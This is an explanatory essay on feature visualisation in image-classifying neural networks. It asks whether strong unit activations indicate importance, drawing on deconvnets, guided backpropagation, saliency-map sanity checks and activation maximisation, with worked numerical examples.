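# Whether strong neuron activations indicate importance in feature visualisation of neural networks

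## What are activations, and what could it mean for one to be important?

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for finding what the parts of an artificial neural network respond to. The network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "school bus", by passing numbers through many simple computing elements. A researcher picks one element, looks for the images or texts that make it respond most strongly, and infers from them what the element detects. If its strongest responses all come from pictures of dog faces, it appears to detect dog faces. Concluding that a strong response is also important, in the sense that the network's output depends heavily on it, requires a separate argument, which depends on what a response is and what "important" means.

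### Units, weights and feature maps

The computing elements go by several names. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. "Unit" is the least loaded of the four. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant of its own, the bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the result is

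a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

and this number a is the unit's activation on that input. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 1 and −0.5 and a bias of 1, the total is 1.5, and so is the activation. Raise the second input to 8 and the total falls to −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A zero can therefore mean a near miss or a very poor match, and nothing later in the network can tell the two apart.

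Units sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the outputs are right on a large set of examples, so nobody decides in advance what a given unit will respond to. AlexNet, the image classifier that made this approach famous, has 8 layers and 60 million weights and biases (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*).

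AlexNet and most of the other networks in the early work on feature visualisation are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, the weights form a small grid, or filter, perhaps three pixels by three. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so a filter of that size has 27 weights and a bias. The layer applies the same filter at every position in the image, producing one activation per position. These activations form a feature map, a grid showing where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. The filter and its map make up one channel, and a layer may have hundreds of channels.

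Researchers often treat a whole channel as a single unit, which requires reducing its activation map to one number. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, average over all positions. Another option is to take the maximum. The choice can determine which channel counts as "strongly active". For example, if one channel's map has a value of 50 at one of its 100 positions and zeros elsewhere, and another's has a value of 2 everywhere, the first channel is 25 times as active as the second by the maximum but a quarter as active by the average.

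An activation affects the next layer only through its outgoing weights. Each unit in that layer multiplies the activation by one of these weights and adds the product to its total. Even a huge activation has almost no effect on a unit if the weight is near zero, and a strong activation lowers the unit's total if the weight is negative.

### Three senses of "important"

People who call an activation important may mean any of three things. One is input relevance, or how much each part of the input contributed to the activation. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a tree branch. The picture alone doesn't show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch, but a measure of input relevance would. The measure works backwards from the unit to the pixels, so it doesn't use the unit's outgoing weights.

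Output effect is how much the network's output would change if someone altered or removed the activation. Most people mean this when they call a unit important without qualification. The effect depends on which output is measured, since the same activation may determine the score for "school bus" and barely affect the score for "volcano".

Another consideration is representativeness, or how well a unit's strongest responses reflect its behaviour over all inputs. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common practice of studying the nine images that activate a unit most, and warn that these may reflect only one of several kinds of feature the unit prefers. They cite a face-detecting unit that responds to both human and lion faces. If its top nine images were all of people, they would represent its strongest responses accurately but would not show that it also responds to lion faces.

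Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. We can know exactly which pixels produced an activation and still not know whether removing it would change the output. In their review, Barrett and colleagues discuss what single neurons represent under the heading of receptive fields, and separately discuss how relevant they are to the overall computation under the heading of ablation.

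### A worked example

Ablation means silencing a unit, usually by setting its activation to zero and running the rest of the network as before, and measuring how the network's output changes. Suppose three units, A, B and C, feed a score for the class "dog", which is the sum of each unit's activation times its outgoing weight.

| Unit | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the score | Score after ablating the unit |
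|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | −1.2 |
| C | 5 | −0.4 | −2 | 3.8 |

With all three units in place, the score is 0.8 + 3 − 2 = 1.8. Ranking the units by activation gives A, C, B, and ranking them by how much removing each one changes the score gives the reverse, B, C, A. Removing A, the most active unit, lowers the score to 1.0, while removing B, the least active, lowers it to −1.2.

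C has a high activation and a large negative effect, so ablating it more than doubles the score. If someone presented the images that strongly activate C as examples of what the network counts towards "dog", they would be showing features that lower the score.

Many researchers ablate a unit by replacing its activation with its average over a dataset instead of with zero, because zero may be an abnormal value for the unit. If B's average activation were 0.9, this would lower the score only from 1.8 to 1.5. Both results are correct, but ablation to zero measures how much of the score comes from B being active at all, while ablation to the average measures how much comes from B being more active than usual.

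In this simple case, the contribution column already gives the effect of ablating each activation to zero. The sensitivity of the score to each activation is the outgoing weight, and multiplying activation by sensitivity (gradient × activation) gives 0.8, 3 and −2. With more layers in between, this product only estimates the effect of ablation.

Real networks need not pair large activations with small weights as this example does, and training might well produce the opposite. How often the two rankings disagree in practice is an empirical question. But whatever the numbers, a larger activation alone doesn't show that a unit has a larger effect, because activations can be rescaled without changing the network's output. Multiplying A's incoming weights and bias by ten raises its activation from 8 to 80, since scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor.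 Dividing A's outgoing weight by ten, to 0.01, then keeps its contribution at 0.8. The altered network gives the same output as the original on every input.

When we compare a single unit's responses to different inputs, the outgoing weight stays fixed, so an activation of 8 adds twice as much to the score as an activation of 4. The intuition that strong means important is sound here, at least where the score is a plain sum. It is mistaken to apply that intuition to comparisons between units, or to forget how rarely the unit reaches 8.

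### Preferred stimuli and the neuron doctrine

The intuition is older than artificial networks. From the 1950s on, neurophysiologists used fine electrodes to record the electrical impulses of single nerve cells in animals, and searched for whatever made each cell fire most. The term "receptive field" reflects this search. It usually refers to the region of stimulus space that makes a cell fire, but as Barrett and colleagues point out, researchers often use it for the "preferred stimulus", the one that produces the strongest response.

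In an early find, the British physiologist Horace Barlow reported in 1953 that some cells in the frog's retina were especially sensitive to small moving objects. According to Mollon (1977), in *The Feature Detector*, Barlow noted that they could serve the frog well as "fly detectors". The most famous find was partly luck. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had been recording for hours from one cell in a cat's visual cortex when it suddenly responded as they slid a black dot into their instrument. *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel's recollection that the cell "went off like a machine gun". Such cells had until then stayed silent when shown spots of light and dark, because they responded to edges and bars at particular angles.

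In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel described 303 cortical cells. One did not respond to round spots of any size, and they found only by trying many shapes that it responded to a narrow horizontal slit of light. For cells that preferred a slit, turning it by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Hubel and Wiesel also had a practical reason to look for strong responses. An electrode can pass a quiet cell without detecting it, so they kept stimulating the retina as they advanced the electrode. Otherwise they would have missed every cell that did not fire spontaneously.

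Barlow turned such findings into a theory in a 1972 essay, *Single Units and Sensation*, which proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018) set out its five "dogmas" in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*. The first is that the nervous system is best understood at the level of cells and their interactions. The second is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that experience and development match each neuron's "trigger feature" to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings. The fourth is that a perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons, chosen from a very large number, each representing something about as complex as a word's meaning. The fifth is that a high firing rate in such a neuron corresponds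 to "high certainty that the trigger feature is present".

If all this is right, a cell's strongest response is the obvious thing to study, because only a few cells are active at any moment, those few carry the perception, and a cell firing at its maximum rate signals the clearest case of its feature. Barlow proposed the dogmas as hypotheses compatible with the known facts. He rejected the "grandmother cell", a single neuron for a single person or concept, because it doesn't account for how one perception overlaps with others. A later definition, quoted in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, is blunter. It describes the receptive field as the feature that activates a neuron and "defines its function", which equates what excites a cell with what the cell does.

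Even if strong firing indicates certainty that an edge is present, as Barlow's fifth dogma holds, its importance depends on whether it makes a difference to the cells downstream. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* makes this objection to the standard reading of Hubel and Wiesel. Calling a cell's firing a representation of an edge assumes that other parts of the brain use that firing, when they might instead use the pattern across many cells or the timing of the first impulses. Mollon describes a model of motion perception, going back to the physiologist Sigmund Exner, in which one cell responds to leftward movement and another to rightward movement, and equal output from the two means that nothing is moving. In this model, the meaning of a high rate in the leftward cell depends on the rate in the rightward cell.

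Neuroscientists have also begun to study the images that make a neuron fire least. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded from the visual cortex of macaques, trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses, and used the predictions to rank 1.2 million images for every neuron. Many neurons fired at a moderate rate even to a blank grey screen, and for these the images at the bottom of the ranking were as similar to one another as the images at the top. One kind of feature raised the firing rate and a different kind lowered it. In area V4, a middle stage of visual processing, an image's similarity to the two extremes accounted on average for 23% of the variance in such a neuron's predicted activity, compared with 4% when random images replaced the extremes. Other neurons stayed close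 to silent for most images, and for them only the preferred images had predictive value. Barlow's doctrine seems to fit these neurons well, but to miss the information that the first group carries by firing less.

Researchers studying artificial networks adopted both the method and the outlook. Klindt and colleagues call feature visualisation the "single-unit electrophysiology" of artificial networks, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that single neurons were a natural place to start because they had been so useful in the study of brains. Activation maximisation, the most elaborate version of the search, uses the network itself to compute an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible.

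Researchers can examine artificial networks much more directly than brains, though. Mollon admitted in 1977 that physiologists had a good idea of the trigger features of many cells but knew very little about the wiring behind them. Silencing one cell in a living brain and measuring the consequences was even harder, and Barrett and colleagues still listed it as a technical obstacle in 2018. For much of its history, single-cell physiology had little besides responses to go on. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can inspect every weight, ablate any unit and run the same image again.

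## What do feature maps and deconvolution show?

The most direct way to look inside a convolutional network is to display its feature maps as greyscale images. Each pixel represents one activation, and stronger activations appear brighter.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, built a viewer that does this live, with images from a webcam. Their network was nearly identical to AlexNet. Its fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 channels, each with a 13 by 13 map. The viewer tiles these maps into a grid that changes as the user moves in front of the camera. Channel 151 responded to the faces of humans, a cat and lions, even as pose, scale and lighting changed. None of the 1,000 classes in the training data was "face". Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect faces because they are useful partial information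 for classifying other things.

The display shows everything that passes through a layer, but not what the next layer does with it. Comparing the brightness of different maps can also be misleading. In the first layer, Yosinski and colleagues found that the five filters for the broadest, most gradual edges had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest edges averaged 5.4. They reasoned that the next layer may need larger weights on the fine-edge filters to combine both kinds of information. If this tentative hypothesis is right, trained networks contain pairs like units A and B in the earlier worked example, where the fainter unit has the larger outgoing weight.

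### From an activation back to the pixels

A feature map shows where a channel responded but not what it responded to. One cell in conv5 depends on a large patch of the image, and anything in that patch might have caused the activation. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) addresses this with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers of a trained classifier in reverse. The deconvnet is not trained itself and reuses the classifier's weights.

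Max-pooling, which the classifier uses between some layers, cannot be reversed exactly. It shrinks each map by dividing it into small regions and passing on only the largest activation in each, so the other values are lost. Zeiler and Fergus therefore record where each maximum was, and call these records "switches".

1. Run an image through the classifier, recording the switches.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
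3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch gives, with zeros in the rest of the region.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero. The classifier's own activations are never negative after a ReLU, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstruction to obey the same rule.
5. Filter: apply the layer's filters in transposed form, which in practice means flipping them vertically and horizontally.
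6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

A transposed filter takes the single number that a filter computed from a patch, multiplies it by each of the filter's weights, and writes the results over a patch. For example, a one-dimensional filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 responds to a bright spot between darker neighbours. If its activation is 4, the transposed filter writes −4, 8 and −4 to three positions in the layer below, which reproduces the same pattern. When several activations write to the same position, their values add up.

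No step adds a constant, so doubling the chosen activation doubles every value in the projection and changes only the picture's overall contrast. The calculation uses only the weights between the pixels and the chosen unit, so the picture shows which parts of the input are relevant to that unit. Zeiler and Fergus describe it as resembling a small piece of the original image, with each structure weighted by its contribution to the activation.

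"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also claims that, because the classifier was trained to tell classes apart, the projections "implicitly show which parts of the input image are discriminative". This bolder claim is closer to one about how features affect the output, but the argument for it is indirect. Training does favour features that help to separate classes, but a feature that helps with some images need not help with the one shown.

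### The nine strongest activations

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations across the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and projected each one separately. A single projection would show one thing that excites the map, while nine also show how much that thing can vary while the response stays strong, which is what they mean by the map's invariance.

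The image patches appear next to the projections, and comparing the two can be informative. For one map in layer 5, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all highlighted grass in the background. The projections became more complex with depth. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses.

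The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve AlexNet. In the first two layers, they showed filters that covered very coarse and very fine detail but little in between, and artefacts from sampling the image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first layer's filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4, and classification improved. This is decent evidence that such pictures contain real information about a network, but it concerns the design of whole layers, not the importance of any one strong activation.

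As noted earlier, a unit's top nine images may show only one of the things it responds to, and projecting them doesn't solve this problem. Yosinski and colleagues describe a conv5 channel whose top nine images all show dog faces. In their viewer, the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. No flower appears in the nine images, so none can appear in their projections, however accurately the deconvnet explains each activation.

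### The occlusion test

Zeiler and Fergus checked their projections by sliding a grey square across an image. At each position they recorded the total activation of the layer-5 map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image. They also recorded the probability the network gave the correct class, and the label with the highest probability. They show the results for three images.

In one image, of a Pomeranian dog with a ball, the strongest feature map responds to the dog's face. When a square covers the face, the map's activity and the probability of "pomeranian" both fall. If the ball is still visible, the network's prediction becomes "tennis ball".

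In a picture of a car, the strongest map responds to text on the bodywork, but the classifier is most sensitive to the wheel. In the remaining picture, which contains several objects, the strongest map responds to human faces, but the probability of the correct class depends on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus comment only briefly that the classifier "uses multiple feature maps".

This is a good test of input relevance. The projection implies that a certain region drives the map, and covering that region does reduce the map's activity. If the projection had highlighted the wrong part of the image, the test could have exposed the error. Zeiler and Fergus reasonably took the result as support for their other visualisations, although they checked only a few.

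The results give much less support to the idea that strong activation indicates an effect on the output. In two of the three images, the most active map in the layer responded to something other than what the decision mostly depended on. Covering the text removes what activates the text map, but covering the wheel harms the classification more. Someone who looked only at the strongest map and its projection would have picked the wrong part of the image as the basis of the decision.

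Three images are too few to estimate how often this happens. The test also hides parts of the image rather than silencing units. Covering the wheel weakens every map that responds to wheels, perhaps dozens of them, so the text map may still have had a larger effect than any one of those maps. It may also have mattered for classes other than the correct one. Settling this would require ablating the maps themselves. Still, the two images show that the strongest response in a layer can be to something that is not decisive for the answer.

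### Guided backpropagation

The deconvnet depends heavily on its switches. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling and found that the deconvnet no longer produced sharp, recognisable pictures for the higher layers. Their explanation was that a unit in a low layer responds to more or less one pattern, which the deconvnet can reconstruct from the weights alone. A unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so the deconvnet needs information from a particular image to reconstruct any of them. Switches provide that information, but they point out that the deconvnet is then not directly visualising what the network has learned.

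Guided backpropagation combines the deconvnet with ordinary backpropagation, the standard way of computing how much a chosen activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. Both methods send a signal down through the same layers, and they differ mainly in what happens at a ReLU. Backpropagation passes the signal on only if the unit was active when the image went through. The deconvnet passes it on only if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation passes it on only if both conditions are met.

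| Unit's activation on the way up | Signal arriving from above | Gradient passes on | Deconvnet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative signal at an active unit means that the unit is lowering the activation under study. Guided backpropagation removes these signals at every layer, so its pictures tend to show only what raises the activation. They are much cleaner than those of the gradient or the deconvnet, and the method doesn't need switches. But the result is no longer a true gradient, and Springenberg and colleagues judged the improvement by how the pictures looked.

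### Does the picture depend on the unit?

Switches and ReLU patterns both come from the image and don't depend on which unit the researcher has chosen, so they could determine most of the resulting picture. In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the output of these reversed networks is "mainly determined by the bottleneck information rather than by which neuron is selected", where the bottleneck information is what the method records during the forward pass.

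Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why. Consider a small network with one convolutional layer and random weights, which has learned nothing. On any patch of an image, about half the filters respond. A filter responds only when its total is positive, so the weights of the responding filters all lean, however slightly, towards the patch. Guided backpropagation adds these weights together, using multipliers that are never negative. Over many filters the random differences cancel, and the shared part that remains is the patch. If x is the input image and s is the picture for class k, the result is, up to scale,

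sₖ(x) ≈ x

The right-hand side does not depend on the class k, so an untrained network produces a sharp copy of the photograph whichever output the researcher selects. The plain gradient of the same network is noise, because its multipliers are negative as often as positive and the filters cancel out. The copy requires a realistic number of filters. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 takes at most on the order of a thousand.

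The deconvnet also produces noise in this small network, but adding max-pooling makes it behave like guided backpropagation. The max-pooling switches mostly mark places where a filter responded, so they replace the ReLU pattern that the deconvnet lacks.

With trained rather than random weights, the recovery is only partial. The first layer discards patches without edges, and higher convolutional layers discard more, including much of the background. Nie and colleagues tested whether the pictures depend on the chosen class. Using VGG-16, a trained 16-layer classifier, they compared the pictures for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images. The gradient pictures differed far more between classes than those from the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat.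 The gradient picture changed a great deal, while the other two hardly changed.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a general test for the same concern. A picture that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones in 17 stages, from the top layer down, and reported that the guided backpropagation picture stayed the same throughout. The gradient and Grad-CAM pictures changed. (Grad-CAM weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by the sensitivity of a class score.) When they trained networks on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the input. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

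Part of this result came from a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug had kept the guided backpropagation pictures identical even after randomisation reached the early layers, which do affect the pictures. The main finding still held. Sixt and colleagues saw no change when they randomised only the last layer, and they found that the deconvnet and most related methods were also insensitive to later layers.

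It is unclear how much these results weaken the case for Zeiler and Fergus's method, because most of the tests start from a class score at the top of the network, while Zeiler and Fergus started from single activations in the middle. Only convolutional layers lie between a layer-5 map and the pixels, and according to Nie and colleagues, training those layers does affect the picture. The grass example also fits badly with the idea that a projection merely copies the image, since the foreground objects disappeared. The projections probably do contain some information about the unit, but it is harder to tell how much. Each map's projections come from its own nine images, so differences between two maps' projections may largely reflect differences between the photographs. A better comparison would project several units from the same image patch. Given what Mahendran and Vedaldi found, those projections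 might look similar.

### Replies to the sanity checks

Defenders of these methods have questioned the tests more than the principle behind them. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accept that a picture must depend on the network to explain it, but argue that the choice of task can confound the result. An ordinary photograph usually has one main object, so a trained and an untrained network may both yield a picture of it. Yona and Greenfeld built images containing two objects and trained networks to label only one. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and it passed the test because its pictures differed visibly from those of a random network. The plain gradient also passed.

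In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed to a conflict between the randomisation test and another kind of evidence. They blurred the image regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient on this measure, although it does badly under randomisation. They showed that pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation test, since noise always changes. In their view, the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a picture, but it shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

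The blurring result isn't conclusive either. Sixt and colleagues cite a benchmark that removes the highest-scoring pixels and then retrains the network from scratch, so that the altered images no longer differ from its training data. Guided backpropagation did worse on this benchmark than choosing pixels at random.

Binder and colleagues explain the conflict by arguing that strongly active regions tend to dominate the output even after randomisation, so a faithful picture should still show them. Suppose the weights above a layer are random, and its activations fall into a strong group and a weak group of equal number, with the strong ones ten times as large. If the strong group's total contribution to a unit above is positive, their theorem gives a chance of about 3% that the weak group contributes more.

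This argument supports the intuition. Someone who knows nothing about the outgoing weights should guess that the stronger activations matter more. But that guess depends on how many activations are in each group (with a hundred times as many weak activations, the 3% becomes 25%), and it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the size of the activations. Training may well relate them, as the hypothesis about coarse and fine edges suggests.

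In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extended the result of Nie and colleagues to a wider family of methods, under milder assumptions about the random weights. They conclude that the pictures these methods produce show which information from the input the network used, not how important each pixel was. The information used and the important pixels often overlap, since a trained network discards much of the background and keeps the outline of the object. On this account, guided backpropagation does well in the blurring test because its high-scoring pixels each feed many active units, so blurring them disrupts the decision.

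Zheng and colleagues then tested the explanation based on strong activations. In VGG-16, they projected back only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, and separately only the weakest 10% of those above zero, and measured how closely each result resembled the input image. For the lower layers, the resemblance differed noticeably between the two. For the higher layers, projections from the weakest activations resembled the image as closely as those from the strongest.

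## What does activation maximisation find?

Activation maximisation repeatedly changes an image's pixels to make a chosen unit respond more strongly. This means it isn't limited to showing how the unit responds to existing images, as feature maps and deconvolution are.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, four years before the deconvnet. They first considered collecting the dataset images that activate a unit most. But it wasn't clear how many images to keep or how to identify what they had in common, and perhaps only part of each image was causing the response. They decided instead to search all possible inputs for one that maximises the unit's activation.

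### The objective and the search

If a(x) is a unit's activation on input x, activation maximisation looks for

x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here "argmax" means the input that makes a(x) largest. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number, which Erhan and colleagues set to the average norm of the images in their dataset. Without some limit on x, a(x) may have no largest value. For example, if a unit adds up weighted pixels, doubling the contrast of a picture it responds to doubles the response, and we can keep doubling it.

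For a first-layer unit, the input of fixed norm that maximises activation is the unit's own filter, scaled to that norm, so no search is necessary. Suppose the unit has two inputs, with weights 3 and 4 and no bias, and the norm must be 1. The best input is the weight vector divided by its length, (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Putting everything into the input with the larger weight, (0, 1), gives an activation of 4.

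Deeper layers have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They computed the gradient by backpropagation, moved the image a small step along it, rescaled the image to the required norm, and repeated these steps until the activation barely increased. In the example, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0), where the activation is 3, a step of 0.1 times the gradient gives (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling gives roughly (0.96, 0.29), where the activation is about 4.04, and further steps approach (0.6, 0.8). In a deep network, the gradient depends on the image, and the search may stop at a local peak that isn't the highest one.

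If the weights were 6 and 8, the optimal input would still be (0.6, 0.8), but the activation would be 10. The picture shows which pattern activates the unit most, but not how large its activations are. The objective also leaves out the unit's outgoing weights.

Erhan and colleagues justified the method by suggesting that the maximising pattern "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", where "first-order" means only a first approximation. Even if the pattern does represent what the unit is doing, that does not imply that the rest of the network depends on the unit.

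### Digits and small patches

The experiments used a deep belief network, which learns to generate data like its training examples, and a stacked denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore corrupted inputs. One dataset contained 2.5 million handwritten digits, made by distorting images from MNIST, a standard collection. The other contained 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. The networks shown in the published pictures had learned without labels. They had no classification for a unit to influence, so these experiments could not have tested a unit's effect on the output in that sense.

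For each unit, Erhan and colleagues started the search from nine images of random noise. Most of the nine led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many peaks. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these units tended to have one dominant peak. However, all nine starts were the same kind of noise, so the search could have missed a second peak far from such noise.

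The patterns made sense. In the third layer, some units in the digit networks preferred shapes resembling digits. Units in the networks trained on natural image patches preferred gratings or corners.

Erhan and colleagues also checked whether each pattern was specific to its unit. They fed each unit's pattern into the network and recorded how strongly the units responded, scaling each unit's responses to discount units that respond to almost everything. The strongest scaled responses mostly came from units shown their own patterns. This is good evidence that the search had found something about the particular unit, which was in doubt for guided backpropagation.

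Another experiment shows how far an optimum can be from ordinary inputs. Erhan and colleagues fixed one unit of the deep belief network in the "on" state and let the network generate images. The results looked like whole digits, while activation maximisation gave patterns more like parts of images. They suggested that the parts might describe the unit more accurately, since a whole digit also involves many other units. That seems right if the aim is to isolate what the unit responds to. But the network normally receives whole digits, and the optimum need not be a possible image, because Erhan and colleagues let pixel values go outside the range of the data. They did this because keeping the values inside that range gave worse pictures.

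On somewhat larger patches, of 20 by 20 pixels, searches from different starting points no longer converged to a single peak. Erhan and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of the larger patches. They doubted that a simple picture of a high-layer unit would always exist, although they hoped that convolutional networks would help. An ImageNet photograph has more than a hundred times as many pixels as one of these patches.

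### Maximising a class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network much like AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose units in the last layer, where each unit's activation is the score for one class. For a class c and an image I, they looked for the image that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

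where S_c is the score and λ sets how heavily the search penalises extreme pixel values. The penalty replaces the fixed norm. In the two-input example, the optimum is now the weights divided by 2λ, or (3, 4) when λ is 0.5 and (0.3, 0.4) when it is 5. The pattern is the same and only the contrast changes. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image, climbed the gradient, and added the average training image to the result. A single picture often contained several aspects of a class's appearance.

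Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw class score because a class's probability can rise just because other classes' scores fall. A classifier computes probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two classes scoring 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73%. Lowering the second score to −3 raises that to over 99%, without adding any evidence for the first class. When they tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less distinct.

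Whether a strong activation indicates importance depends heavily on whether the unit is a hidden unit or an output unit. A hidden unit's effect depends on its outgoing weights and the later layers, whereas an output unit's activation is a class score, and the network chooses the class with the highest score. For an output unit, finding what makes the activation large is therefore nearly the same as finding what makes the network favour that class.

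Maximising a class's score does not guarantee that the network will choose that class, because the network chooses by comparing scores. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to score highly for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the impala score may even end up higher. Similarly, a hidden unit may not be the most active one in its layer when the search ends. To find out what distinguishes a unit from others in its layer, researchers can maximise its softmax value across the layer, or the logarithm of that value, instead of its raw activation. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the logarithm because it is easier to optimise. They suspect that others got poor images from maximising probabilities because the search worked badly, not because probabilities take other classes into account.

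### Why the search needs a prior

Maximising an activation without constraining the image to look natural usually gives a poor image. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees fine-grained noise. If the optimisation starts from a photograph, it can produce an adversarial example, an image that looks almost unchanged but gets a completely different label.

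In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) trace some of the noise to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They don't think these parts of the architecture explain all of it. They also note that a long enough search tends to reveal some of what the unit detects, although the noise still dominates.

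The usual remedy is an image prior, a preference for some images over others that doesn't depend on the unit. The search then maximises

a(x) − R(x)

where R(x) is large for images the researcher considers unnatural. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced a prior based on total variation, which in its simplest form adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 10, 0 and 10 has a total variation of 30, while a row with values 0, 3, 7 and 10 has a total variation of 10.

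Suppose the striped row gives an activation of 12 and the smooth row 9. If R is 0.1 times the total variation, the striped row scores higher, 9 to 8. If R is 0.2 times the total variation, the smooth row scores higher, 7 to 6. The researcher's choice of multiplier therefore determines which pattern appears as the preferred stimulus, even though the unit is the same. Olah and colleagues warn that such penalties also suppress real edges, not just noise.

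Other priors work less directly. Some methods blur the image slightly at every step. Before each step, Olah and colleagues randomly shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and rescale it by up to 5%. Only patterns that survive these changes can accumulate.

Nguyen and colleagues give a probabilistic account of what all these priors do. If p(x) is the probability of an image and p(y|x) is the probability that the unit's feature is present in it, the search climbs the gradient of

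log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first term comes from the network and the second from the prior. Penalising the squared norm amounts to assuming that images follow a bell-shaped distribution around the average image. Omitting the prior doesn't give a neutral view of the unit, because it treats all images as equally likely, including the countless images of noise.

The search procedure also affects the result. Olah and colleagues describe the image as a sum of wave patterns of different fineness, with colours separated so that they vary independently, and adjust those waves instead of the pixels. This keeps the objective's peaks the same but changes which direction is steepest, so the search may reach a different peak, and the pictures look quite different. They ran most of their searches for 2,560 steps and found that pictures kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially.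 This suggests that many published "maxima" come from searches that stopped before reaching a peak.

### Learned priors

The most realistic pictures come from using a neural network as the prior. Nguyen and colleagues trained a generator to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into something resembling an ImageNet photograph. The search adjusts those numbers, not the pixels, until the generated image strongly activates the chosen unit, so it can find only images that the generator can produce. The results resemble the nine real images that activate the unit most.

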